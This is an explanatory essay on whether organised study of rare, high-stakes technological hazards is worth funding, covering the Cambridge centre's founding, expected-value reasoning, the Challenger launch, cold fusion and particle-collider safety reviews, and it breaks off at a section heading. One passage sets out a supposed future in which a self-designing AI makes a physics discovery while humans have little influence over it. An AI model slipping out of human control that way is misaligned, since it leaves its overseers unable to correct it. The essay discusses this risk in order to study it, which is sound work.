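# Existential risk from technology as a research priority: how to judge the case for organised study of rare, high-stakes hazards

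## What organised study of existential risk is and where the idea came from

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a catastrophe that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential. The usual candidates include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, advanced artificial intelligence (AI), extreme climate change and asteroid impacts. Scientists have warned about some of these since the 1940s. Organised study means research by a body with staff, money and a mandate to cover the whole range of these risks. Universities began to house such bodies in the 2000s. Their advocates argue that a small research effort can lower the chance of the worst outcomes enough to justify its cost.

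### The Cambridge centre

In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, a New York Times essay, the philosopher Huw Price (2013) describes sharing a taxi in Copenhagen in the summer of 2011 with Jaan Tallinn, one of the team behind Skype. Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an AI-related accident as from heart disease or cancer. Price had heard the idea that AI might be dangerous, but never from anyone so well established in the software business. He was about to take up a chair at Cambridge named after Bertrand Russell, who spent his last years campaigning against nuclear war. Price introduced Tallinn to Martin Rees, a cosmologist and former president of the Royal Society whom he already knew at Cambridge, and whose own warnings were mostly about biotechnology.

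In November 2012 the University of Cambridge announced that the three of them were proposing a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), to look at biotechnology, nanotechnology, extreme climate change and AI. In his essay two months later, Price wrote that the aim was to use the combined intellectual power of many gifted people to "shift some probability from the bad side to the good". This was a modest aim, since it promised neither to eliminate a hazard nor to predict a disaster. In the university's announcement, Price asked only for "a little of our intellectual resources". He wanted an old university to do the work partly because some of these ideas sound like science fiction. He thought that was a danger in itself, because risks that sound silly may never be seriously investigated.

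The people Price met agreed that the subject mattered but disagreed about which hazard deserved priority. A Cambridge zoologist feared designer bacteria and found the AI worry far-fetched by comparison. Price had not seen a strong case for pessimism as deep as Tallinn's in the taxi (he adds that Tallinn is not always that gloomy), but he also saw no compelling grounds for confidence that humanity would survive the arrival of machine intelligence in reasonable shape. This disagreement is a little awkward for a new field, because people who share a conclusion but dispute the premises may share only a temperament. It is also a fair reason to fund them to work in one place and check each other's work.

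The founders announced CSER before it had premises or long-term funding, according to a 2013 progress note, *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study*. Tallinn donated the money to set it up, and an existing humanities centre at Cambridge agreed to host it. Price and Rees, with the economist Partha Dasgupta and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, asked the European Research Council to fund a five-year research programme. CSER is now part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity.

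### The seat belt

Price ends his essay by comparing the founding of such a centre to wearing a seat belt, an analogy he credits to Tallinn. Most people agree that seat belts make sense, even though a crash is unlikely and a belt might not help in one, and occasionally makes things worse. People also leave belts off for bad reasons, particularly in taxis, because they feel optimistic, think caution is uncool, or worry about hurting the driver's feelings. Usually it makes no difference, but sometimes somebody gets needlessly hurt. Price suspects that worrying about catastrophe has a similar image problem.

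The seat-belt comparison answers two quick objections, that a disaster probably won't happen and that the institute might not help. Both points apply to seat belts, which people sensibly wear anyway, so neither is enough to defeat the proposal. (Price later argued more directly about where the burden of proof lies.) But the comparison also gives the centre some credibility it had not earned. Engineers know how well seat belts work from a great many crashes, and buckling one takes a couple of seconds. Nobody has a similar record for institutes that try to prevent unprecedented disasters, and an institute's budget could pay for other things. Someone can therefore accept everything Price says about seat belts and still doubt that the centre would help prevent a disaster.

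### What counts as existential

The standard definition of existential risk goes back to *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), which sorts risks by how many people they threaten and how badly. A risk may be personal, local or global in scope. It is endurable if people can recover from it or cope with it, and terminal if it kills them or cripples them irreversibly. For example, car theft is a personal, endurable risk, while genocide is a local, terminal one. Existential risks are both global and terminal, and would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

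The word "permanently" excludes disasters from which humanity could eventually recover, such as a world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade. Bostrom called these disasters endurable, but added that endurable does not mean acceptable. The common name for a worldwide disaster of this kind is a global catastrophe.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why the subject cannot be defined simply as extinction. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so only premature extinction can count. Some disasters would also leave people alive but with nearly everything lost. A nuclear war or pandemic might reduce the survivors to subsistence, with advanced civilisation never re-emerging. A totalitarian government might use new technology to control the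 whole world permanently, or climate change might permanently cut the number of people the Earth can support. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, covers such cases with three classes besides extinction, in which humanity stagnates permanently, develops in a way that is irremediably flawed, or reaches a good position and later ruins it.

However, Greaves concludes that the definition works only if "potential" means something like the value one can expect from the future, given the probabilities. Greaves imagines a world dictatorship that will almost certainly last until humanity dies out, but has about a 1% chance of falling. If potential meant the best future still possible, the dictatorship would not have reduced it at all, since the good future remains possible, and that is plainly wrong. On Greaves's reading, whether a collapse or a tyranny counts as existential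 depends on a forecast of recovery, and careful people may forecast differently.

Price used the term more narrowly in 2013, to mean catastrophic risks to the species that are "our fault", in the sense that they arise from human technologies. This excludes asteroid strikes, which Bostrom's definition includes. Price concentrated on technology because scientists have already studied natural hazards comparatively well and because those hazards are arguably smaller. The second reason has decent support. Bostrom points out that humanity has survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, so they are unlikely to end the species in the next hundred. We have no such record of surviving technologies that do not yet exist. According to Bostrom's 2002 paper, an object at least a kilometre across hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years, which is roughly a 1 in 5,000 chance per century.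 Causing human extinction would probably take a larger one.

CSER did not keep to the narrow usage. In later interviews for Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, CSER's executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, gave a definition close to Bostrom's, with an asteroid as the first example. Price now included anything that would wipe out high-tech civilisation and set people back to the dark ages, even if the setback was not permanent. He also discouraged researchers from drawing a sharp line in their daily work between existential risks and merely catastrophic ones, because their interests spanned both. This is a sensible way to run a research centre, but it makes the centre's claims harder to judge, because evidence that a pandemic could kill millions is not evidence that it could end civilisation.

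### Expected value, and two ways to state a reduction

"Shifting probability" has a definite meaning based on expected value. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. Suppose a dam has a 10% chance of failing in the next ten years, and a failure would kill 1,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 10% of 1,000, or 100, although the actual number will be either zero or 1,000. If inspectors can reduce the chance of failure to 8%, expected deaths fall to 80, so the inspectors save 20 lives in expectation.

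They will probably never be able to prove that they made the difference. In 90% of cases the dam would have held without them, and in 8% it fails despite their work. They prevent a failure in the remaining 2%, but to an observer this looks the same as a dam that would have held anyway.

The inspectors cut the risk from 10% to 8%, which is an absolute reduction of 2 percentage points and a relative reduction of 20%, or a fifth of the original risk. Confusing the two can change the answer a great deal. If the dam had started with only a 1% chance of failing, a 20% relative cut would have lowered that to 0.8% and saved 2 lives in expectation instead of 20. An absolute cut of 2 points would have been impossible. A promise to "reduce the risk by 10%" therefore means very little until one knows whether the reduction is absolute or relative and, if it is relative, what the initial risk was. Price's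 phrase about shifting probability describes an absolute change.

The same calculation can include the chance that a precaution does harm. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the inspectors' work goes to plan and the risk of failure is 8%, and a 10% chance that their drilling weakens the dam and raises the risk to 15%. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 15% = 8.7%, and the expected number of lives saved falls from 20 to 13. Leaving aside their wages, the inspectors are still worth having unless the chance of a botched job rises to about 29%. The possibility that a precaution will backfire is therefore not enough to reject it, but someone has to estimate how likely that is.

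### The field before 2012

Organised worry about human survival began with the atomic bomb. Before the first test in 1945, some people feared that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but nobody could yet be sure, so Bostrom counts the test as the first man-made existential risk. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (SJ Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of the field, describes what came next. Scientists from the Manhattan Project founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1945. In 1955 Russell, Albert Einstein and others warned in a manifesto that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. The manifesto led in 1957 to the first of the Pugwash conferences, where scientists discussed how to reduce the nuclear danger. In the early 1980s researchers worked out that soot from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests worldwide,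 which the atmospheric scientist Richard Turco named nuclear winter. Most of this work dealt with one hazard at a time, and much of it was campaigning.

Beard and Torres date the unified field to Bostrom's 2002 paper, which treated the hazards as a single category. Bostrom noted in it that little systematic work existed, and attributed this to the novelty of the technologies, the speculative and interdisciplinary nature of the subject, and a dislike of thinking about anything so depressing. A year later, in *Our Final Century*, Rees surveyed threats from bioweapons to physics experiments and gave civilisation perhaps a 50% chance of surviving the next hundred years. Beard and Torres think that figure has little scientific value, but they credit it with drawing attention to the subject from scholars and the public.

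The first institute of this kind at Oxford opened in 2005, when Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute with an initial term of three years. The money came from James Martin, whose gift to the university was worth more than £70 million, although only a small portion of it went to Bostrom, as a profile called *The misfit prodigy* records. Anders Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a report by one of its researchers, finds it surprising that the institute ever started. Academic funders like a topic with prestige, a track record, a clear target and an obvious department to put it in, and this one had none of them. In the early years the institute had three salaried researchers besides its director. Its first major project, with European Union money, was on the ethics of human enhancement, and its staff sometimes took on less relevant research to pay the bills.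 Still, in 2008 it held a conference on global catastrophic risks that Sandberg regards as a milestone in building an academic community. When Price and his colleagues announced their own centre four years later, Oxford was where he turned for a partner in raising money. (The Oxford institute closed in April 2024, as 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down* reported.)

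### What a proposal has to establish

In the dam example, the expected benefit is the starting risk multiplied by the relative reduction and the number of lives at stake, so 10% × 20% × 1,000 gives 20 lives. The case for an institute has the same form, so the expected benefit is small if any one factor is close to zero. The hazard must therefore be credible, meaning that its probability is not negligible, and the stakes must be large. Research must also be able to reduce the risk, which depends mostly on what people will do with the findings. Even then, the money might do more good elsewhere, whether in a hospital or in another programme against the same hazard.

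Effective altruists, who try to work out where money and effort do the most good, use a similar test. Beard and Torres say they ask how important, tractable and neglected a problem is. Neglect matters because the first researchers in an empty field can often make the easy gains, although a field can also be empty because there is little in it to find. Existential risk looked promising on this measure, at least by Bostrom's count, which found far more scholarly papers on dung beetles than on human extinction.

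Most of Price's essay is about whether the hazard is credible, and he addresses that question only for AI. He says little about whether research could change the odds, beyond saying that it is sensible to think about "whether there's something we can do". He does not compare the centre with other uses of the money.

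## Deciding whether an unlikely hazard deserves investigation

An institute that covers every existential risk will hear of more hazards than it can study, and many of them will sound absurd. It has to decide whether each one is worth an afternoon, a workshop or a grant, usually before anyone has a decent estimate of its probability. It can investigate a hazard without first concluding that the hazard is real.

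### Big bang, low bar

Price (2023) proposed the rule that the worse a possible outcome is, the less probable it must be before we can safely ignore it. He thought that people in dangerous trades already follow this rule, and that public debate lacked only a catchphrase for it as familiar as "correlation is not causation". He suggested "big bang, low bar", which is also the title of his piece.

This reasoning comes from the philosopher Heather Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*. A person judging a hazard can mistakenly dismiss one that is real (a false negative) or act on one that is not (a false alarm). Douglas points out that we expect people to consider the consequences of each mistake. Emergency-room doctors accept many false alarms to avoid sending home anyone who is having a heart attack. Criminal courts instead let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the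 innocent.

Suppose missing a real hazard does harm M, responding to a false alarm does harm F, and acting on a real hazard prevents its harm completely. If the hazard has probability p, ignoring it does p × M harm on average, and acting does (1 − p) × F. Acting is therefore better whenever p is greater than F ÷ (F + M). If missing a heart attack is 999 times as bad as a needless round of tests, doctors should test anyone whose chance of having one is above 1 in 1,000. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when it is at least 91% sure of guilt.

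As M grows, the bar falls towards zero, which is Price's rule. The rule omits F, which also affects the bar. The bar is higher if acting has only a small chance of preventing the harm, because acting then avoids only a small part of M on average.

Douglas argues that scientists should weigh the consequences of error even when they interpret their data. In a 1978 study, researchers fed rats dioxin and made slides of their livers. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about how many of the rats had liver cancer. A pathologist judging the doubtful cases risks weak regulation by calling them healthy and needless regulation by calling them cancerous. Many philosophers dislike letting such considerations affect how scientists interpret data. But as Douglas notes, people widely accept that values may guide the choice of projects,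 and a funder deciding whether to investigate a hazard needs to rely only on this less contentious claim.

### The Challenger launch

Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after launch on 28 January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Cold weather had caused the elastic O-rings that sealed its booster rockets to fail. As Price tells it, engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals, had warned of a catastrophe in a memo six months earlier, and the day before the launch they argued for hours against launching. Thiokol at first recommended a delay. NASA officials objected, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers.

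In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Price describes the managers' figure as a target, but Feynman treats it as their estimate of the risk. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that careful selection and inspection of parts might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

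Feynman also described how the managers justified their confidence to themselves. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a seal to a depth of a third of its radius. In tests, a seal failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. But the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all, and Feynman took the erosion as a warning that nobody understood what was happening.

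This example shows how not to treat experts, but it supports Price's rule less than it seems to. A 1 in 100 chance of killing seven people is not a far-fetched hazard. If the true figure had been 1 in 100,000, launching would have been fairly reasonable. The managers' mistake was to underestimate the risk, and a lower threshold for worrying would not have helped them while they believed their estimate. The engineers also had an unusually strong case, since they knew the seals, could point to damage from earlier flights, and were asking only for a delay. Few people who warn of existential risks are in that position, and Price concedes that expertise is less clear-cut for AI.

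### The Nature editorial

In a 2023 editorial, Nature's editors urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and attend to the risks AI poses today. They dismissed the warnings as "fearmongering narratives". Price and Matthew Connelly, then CSER's director, replied within weeks in *Nature and the Machines* (2023). They argued that anyone who wants to exclude such a risk has to meet a very high standard, and that nobody had met it, least of all the editors of a journal "behind closed doors".

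In his own paper that October, Price called the dismissal "little short of reckless". The worried scientists included leading figures in AI, such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Price saw no sign that Nature had gathered comparable expertise on the other side. He also objected to the editors' suggestion that talk of all-powerful machines helps technology firms attract investment and weakens the case for regulation.

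Price is right that pointing to firms' motives was a poor way to dismiss a hazard, since a firm may profit from a warning that is true. But he does not answer the editors' practical complaint that long-term worries distract from present harms, which ethicists also make in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*. Someone can agree that the long-term risks of AI deserve investigation and still think they get too much attention. Price and Connelly also had an interest, since both had helped to run the kind of centre that benefits from a low threshold for investigation. It seems best to ignore motives on both sides.

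The published version, *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), adds replies to two objections. The first is that the Challenger engineers had objective probabilities and the AI scientists do not. Price answers that the difference is one of degree, because people who manage risks nearly always have to work with rough expert judgements. The second, known as Pascal's mugging, is that a big enough imaginary disaster could justify prohibiting almost anything. He grants the point in general but says it hardly applies to AI, where the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny". If so, AI is a weak test of his rule, because people would take a 5% chance of catastrophe seriously without a special principle. The rule matters for hazards that most experts think are very unlikely, where the objection is also strongest.

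### The comparison with aviation

Price suggests commercial aviation as a guide to how likely a hazard must be to deserve investigation. He roughly estimates that there are 100,000 flights a day and about three serious accidents a year, or around one accident in 10 million flights. He offers this rate as "a very crude upper bound" on the risk we should accept from AI that threatens the species.

A rate of one accident in 10 million flights is less strict than it looks because it does not account for how many people die. If a serious accident kills 150 people, that rate means 0.000015 expected deaths per flight. A catastrophe that kills 8 billion people would have the same expected toll if its probability were about 2 in 10<sup>15</sup>, and nobody could show that a new technology is that safe.

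The answer also depends on whether one compares risk per flight or per year. Three accidents a year kill 450 people, and a catastrophe would have the same expected toll if its chance were about 1 in 18 million per year. Switching from flights to years therefore loosens the limit by a factor of 30 million. The analogy gives no basis for deciding whether AI's equivalent of a flight is the release of one model, a year of research or the whole transition to superhuman machines. It illustrates how little risk we tolerate from aircraft, but it doesn't provide a usable limit for other hazards.

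Price also concludes too quickly from the aviation figure that the threshold for taking the risk seriously is extremely low. The figure is about how much risk to accept when using a technology, and that threshold can differ greatly from the one for taking a risk seriously.

### False alarms and the precautionary principle

Anyone can invent a disaster that would kill everyone, and a standard that admits all of them doesn't help an institute decide where to start. False alarms also take up researchers' time, and officials who have heard many of them may ignore later warnings.

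False alarms do far more harm when people respond with regulation. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, criticises the strong form of that principle, which calls for regulating an activity even if nobody can show that it is likely to do significant harm. Scientists, officials and activists who met at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998 wrote a well-known version that puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Sunstein objects that the principle "leads in no direction at all", because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk, and so the principle forbids them all. A ban on a new medicine, for example, protects some people from its side effects but leaves others untreated. He thinks the principle seems workable only because people overlook some of the risks.

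Sunstein accepts, however, that it makes sense to spend money to prevent a small chance of disaster, and gives the high cost of preventing terrorist attacks as an example. Defenders of a low bar for investigating hazards can therefore reasonably reply that it should be much lower than the bar for restricting a technology.

Under the formula above, investigating a hazard requires less certainty than acting against it, because a false alarm does less harm. In the emergency room, a false alarm leads to a needless heart trace and blood test. If doctors could find out only by opening the patient's chest, they would have to be far more certain before they started. If a needless operation is 250 times as bad as needless tests, the bar for operating is a probability of about 20%, compared with 0.1% for testing. Similarly, a one-in-a-thousand hazard might deserve a few months of a researcher's time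 but fall far short of justifying a ban. The research would have to turn up evidence of danger before anyone took a more drastic step. Investigation also avoids most of Sunstein's paradox, because it forbids nothing in the meantime.

Some investigations are themselves dangerous. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) discusses experiments on H5N1 influenza. Supporters thought the work was necessary for understanding pandemics, while opponents feared that an accident or misuse could cause the kind of pandemic it was meant to prevent. The paper proposes estimating the risk, converting it into a price and adding that to the cost of the research, which can make a study with a small budget very expensive.

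### The reputation trap

Even a sensible threshold for investigating a hazard is useless if nobody is willing to investigate. That worry was one reason for basing the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at an old university, and *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (Price, 2022) discusses it at length.

Price describes a reputation trap, in which scientists who take a disreputable subject seriously risk becoming disreputable themselves. They therefore stay away, and everyone else takes their absence as a sign that the subject is worthless. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren were ridiculed for saying that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, and later won a Nobel Prize for it. Price asks us to imagine the same delay in accepting their discovery if it had been a new route to a pandemic.

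Price's extended example is cold fusion, the claim that nuclear reactions can release useful heat at around room temperature. Physicists mostly abandoned it after others failed to reproduce the original experiment in 1989. Price argued that checking again would cost little, while missing a clean source of energy would be a great loss. He thought a 5% chance that the effect was real would be ample reason to look.

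Cold fusion was an awkward example to choose. In 2015 Price expected the field to become mainstream soon, and was hopeful about a reactor built by an Italian engineer, Andrea Rossi. He made bets with sceptics, and in 2019 the three physicists judging them ruled that neither Rossi nor a rival company had shown the effect to be more likely than not. Google spent $10 million investigating and also found no sign of the original effect. Price took comfort that the judges were relatively open to the idea that the field deserved attention, and that Google had thought it worth investigating.

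Ten million dollars is not much to spend on the chance of a new energy source, and a search can be sensible even if it finds nothing. But each failed test should lower the estimated probability of success, and after enough failures the subject should no longer qualify for investigation. Otherwise, no evidence could ever show that a subject isn't worth investigating. Scientists also can't investigate everything, and a subject's track record is one of the few easily available clues about where to start.

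However, the reputation of the scientists making a claim is only a clue to whether it is true. In 2011 Price and a physicist friend bet a dinner on which of two unlikely claims was true, Rossi's reactor or a report of particles travelling faster than light. The friend chose the particles because respectable scientists had done the work, but their result was wrong because of a loose optical connection.

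### A live test from fundamental physics

In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026), the physicist Adrian Kent, who had earlier criticised the safety reviews for particle accelerators, describes a hazard that almost nobody else is worried about. He suspects that a deeper theory underlies quantum theory and might permit computers far more powerful than quantum ones. In some hypothetical versions of such a theory, finding the answer to a very hard problem would be about as easy as checking it, although he doubts that nature allows the precision this would take. If superhuman AI arrives in the coming decades, an AI might discover the theory before humans do, at a stage when it is designing itself and people have little influence over it. Kent would much rather humans discovered it first, while they are still building in safeguards. He thinks they may have 30 years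 or less to steer physics research.

Kent gives his credences, meaning how probable he thinks each claim is, for two routes to such computers:

| Claim | New kinds of measurement | New laws connected with consciousness |
|---|---|---|
| The physics is real | 10% | 20% |
| It gives much more powerful computing in theory | 4% | 12% |
| It does so in the medium term | 1% | 1% |

Kent expects many readers to find these figures high. His colleague Renato Renner has bet him 100 cases of wine to one that physics will not go beyond the standard theory of measurement by 2040. The bet makes sense for Renner only if he puts the chance below about 1%. Kent's 10% has no deadline, so the two may disagree less than the bet suggests. But Kent says that credences a thousand times smaller than his would still justify supporting research, unless Pascal's mugging turns out to require a very large discount.

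Adding the two routes gives at most a 2% chance of the new computers in the medium term. Even then, a research programme helps only if an AI would otherwise have made the discovery first, the programme changes who makes it, and the future goes better as a result. Kent lists the last condition among the questions to be answered, but gives no figure for it. If, for illustration, the chances of these three conditions are 50%, 1% and 10%, the programme has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of helping. If the 2% figure were a thousand times smaller, that would fall to 1 in 100 million.

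If the stakes are large enough, even an unlikely hazard might be worth paying to investigate. A more serious difficulty is that the research could do harm. If physicists discovered a far more powerful kind of computing, AI developers would presumably use it, and the loss of control that Kent fears might come sooner. Higher stakes magnify the possible harm as much as the possible benefit, so they don't strengthen the argument until somebody has a reason to think that an early human discovery is more likely to help than to hurt.

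Kent's credences therefore justify paying a few people to work through the missing steps, but not a large programme of experiments to make AI safer, though the experiments may well deserve funding as physics. He acknowledges that he lacks definitive answers, and says that scrutinising each hypothesis is a key part of the work he wants. He too has to dismiss some ideas quickly. For example, he sees no plausible reason to expect cold fusion, the subject on which Price accuses others of closing their minds.

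### A workable filter

Kent says that before we let numbers like these sway us, we need a lower bound on the hazard's probability, an upper bound on its impact, and a survey of other hazards for which probability times impact is at least as large. That is a lot to ask at the start, since an investigation would mostly be for finding those bounds, but a funder can begin with something simpler.

Whoever proposes the hazard should write down a causal path from the present to the catastrophe, with each step specific enough for someone else to challenge. The Thiokol engineers could describe how a cold night would lead to a failed seal and then an explosion. Kent can describe most of the path, but not the last step. The claim that "nanotechnology might go badly wrong" doesn't give any steps.

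People with relevant expertise should then say whether they know of anything that rules out each step. They don't have to think the whole scenario is likely. Their expertise has to match the step. A physicist, for example, can judge whether quantum theory might fail but has no special authority on whether humans would use the discovery wisely. A sceptic should have to name the step that fails, because the funder learns nothing from hearing the proposer called a crank.

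There should also be a cheap, safe first study that could change someone's mind. The American government's approach to cold fusion is a decent model, at least in design. Price reports that when the Department of Energy asked 18 reviewers about the evidence in 2004, only a third found it even somewhat convincing, but nearly all 18 agreed that funders should consider well-designed proposals on particular questions. In 2021 one of the department's agencies outlined a plan to first try to establish a single experiment that works on demand, and to fund broader research only if that succeeded. The equivalent for a hazard is to study the weakest step first, and to agree beforehand what result would end the funding.

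If more hazards pass than the budget can cover, the funder will still need Kent's comparison, however rough the numbers are. It also helps to record why the others failed, so that anyone who later finds the missing step knows where to bring it.

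## Estimating the probability of something that has never happened

A funder who compares hazards needs at least rough probabilities, and people have sometimes made them up. One example is the chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, as some had feared. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, reportedly told the novelist Pearl Buck years later that he would have called off the tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could not see how any meaningful calculation had produced that figure. The project's report gave physical reasons not to expect a runaway reaction, but no probability. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up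 "off the top of his head", and that it was far too large.

In a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk* (Beard and Hobson, 2024), SJ Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard. They rated the methods behind them for rigour, handling of uncertainty, ease of use and usefulness to policymakers, and every method did badly on at least one. They concluded that choosing the right method may matter less than applying it carefully, and complained that people who study existential risk keep quoting weak estimates when better ones exist.

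### What the historical record can rule out

The fact that a hazard has never struck is some evidence that the risk is low, because a likely hazard would probably have struck by now. Suppose natural hazards had a 1 in 100,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year. Our species, which is roughly 300,000 years old, would then have had only about a 5% chance of surviving this long. We can therefore reject any higher annual risk with 95% confidence, which leaves a ceiling of about 1 in 1,000 per century. More generally, if an event has not happened in N trials, the 95% ceiling on its probability is about 3 ÷ N per trial.

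The true risk may be far below this ceiling, or zero. The method also assumes that past conditions still hold, so it gives no reassurance about a technology invented last year.

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) point out a subtler problem, which is that nobody can observe the extinction of their own species. Even if some cosmic disaster sterilised the average region of space every 10,000 years, anyone alive to check the record would find that their own planet had escaped. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore recommend evidence that does not depend on our survival, such as the condition of other planets and stars.

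### Near misses and chains of events

A short record can easily miss a serious hazard. Beard, Rowe and Fox imagine that asteroids of a certain size have a 0.4% chance of hitting the Earth each year. There would be about a two-in-three chance of observing no impact in a century. Counting asteroids that passed close by without hitting would give a better idea of the danger.

Researchers have studied nuclear war in a similar way, by counting crises and false alarms. They also have to judge how close each one came to war, and the estimate depends mostly on that judgement. Suppose historians count ten near misses in 80 years, and near misses continue at the same rate. If each has a 1% chance of starting a war, the risk over the next century is about 12%. If each has a 10% chance, the risk is about 72%.

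Another approach is to break a disaster into steps and estimate the probability of each. The standard example is the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Its engineers drew trees of the ways in which parts and safety systems could fail, gave each failure a probability, and combined these into a probability of catastrophe. If a pump and its backup must both fail, the combined probability is the product of their failure probabilities, adjusted for anything that could disable both. If either of two faults would be enough, it is roughly the sum.

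This method works well for a machine whose parts people can list and test. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that it suits advanced AI poorly, because AI systems operate in open-ended settings and nobody can specify all the ways they might fail. Leaving a route to disaster out of the tree amounts to giving that route a probability of zero.

Multiplying probabilities also magnifies errors. Four steps with a 10% chance each have a combined chance of 1 in 10,000, but if each chance is really 30%, the combined chance is 81 times as high. Beard, Rowe and Fox describe two estimates of the chance that influenza research would cause a pandemic. Both multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that safety measures would fail to contain it. The two estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million.

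### The collider safety reviews

Physicists have made an unusually thorough attempt to bound the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe from two particle colliders. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, was built to collide gold nuclei. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, mostly collides protons. In 1999, shortly before RHIC was due to start, press reports raised the possibility that it could destroy the Earth, and Brookhaven's director asked four physicists to investigate. One was Frank Wilczek, whose published comments had set off many of the inquiries, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016).

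The panel's report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, considers three disasters. A collision might create a black hole that swallows the Earth. It might trigger vacuum decay, a change of empty space to a lower-energy state that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Or it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing many strange quarks, which ordinary nuclei lack. A negatively charged strangelet would attract and absorb nuclei, and might keep growing until it had consumed the planet.

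The panel dismissed the risk of black holes because gravity in the collisions would be about 10<sup>22</sup> times weaker than the nuclear force. A strangelet disaster would need strange matter to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it to last long enough, a collision to produce one, and the stable form to be negatively charged. The panel thought each of these unlikely.

The panel also had evidence from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been colliding with matter for billions of years, often at higher energies than any collider can reach. If such collisions were dangerous, we should see the damage. For vacuum decay, the panel used an estimate that about 10<sup>47</sup> comparable collisions have already happened in the part of the universe that could have affected us. RHIC would add about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> in ten years. Dividing the second number by the first gives a ceiling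 of 2 in 10<sup>36</sup> on the probability that RHIC would cause vacuum decay in that time.

For strangelets, the panel looked at the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it and has survived about 10<sup>28</sup> collisions between iron nuclei. But Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) found a gap in this argument in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* Any strangelet created when a cosmic ray hits the Moon would move at close to the speed of light and would probably break up before it came to rest. Head-on collisions between two beams, as at RHIC, could produce a strangelet slow enough to survive.

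They therefore turned to cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Slow strangelets made there would drift into the gas that forms new stars, and would later destroy those stars in explosions resembling supernovae. If p is the chance that one RHIC collision makes a dangerous strangelet, a typical galaxy would lose about 2.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> × p stars a year. Astronomers would have noticed if these explosions added more than about 2.5 supernovae per thousand years, so p must be below 1 in 10<sup>19</sup>. At 20 billion collisions a year, the chance of disaster is below 2 in a billion per year.

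This argument also has a gap. Jaffe and colleagues note that a strangelet might decay before reaching a star but last long enough to do harm on Earth. They consider this far-fetched, and add that no limit is possible if one allows "arbitrarily poor physics assumptions".

A similar review for the LHC, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), calculated that cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth. By the 3 ÷ N rule, the Earth's survival alone would put an upper limit of about 3 in 100,000 on the chance of disaster per programme, which is not very reassuring. But the Sun has undergone the equivalent of about a billion programmes, and the visible universe about 10<sup>31</sup>.

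Slow particles again complicated the argument, because a black hole made at the LHC might stay in the Earth, while one made by a cosmic ray might fly straight through. Physicists expect any such black hole to evaporate almost at once, but nobody has directly observed this, so the reviewers asked what would happen if black holes were stable. White dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even fast black holes. If the dangerous kind existed, it would have destroyed these stars long before they reached the ages astronomers observe. The reviewers concluded that the LHC posed no conceivable threat.

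*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that physicists had published no probability for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, although one of the reviewers, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke of less than 1 in 10<sup>40</sup> at an Oxford conference.

### Kent's objection to a tiny bound

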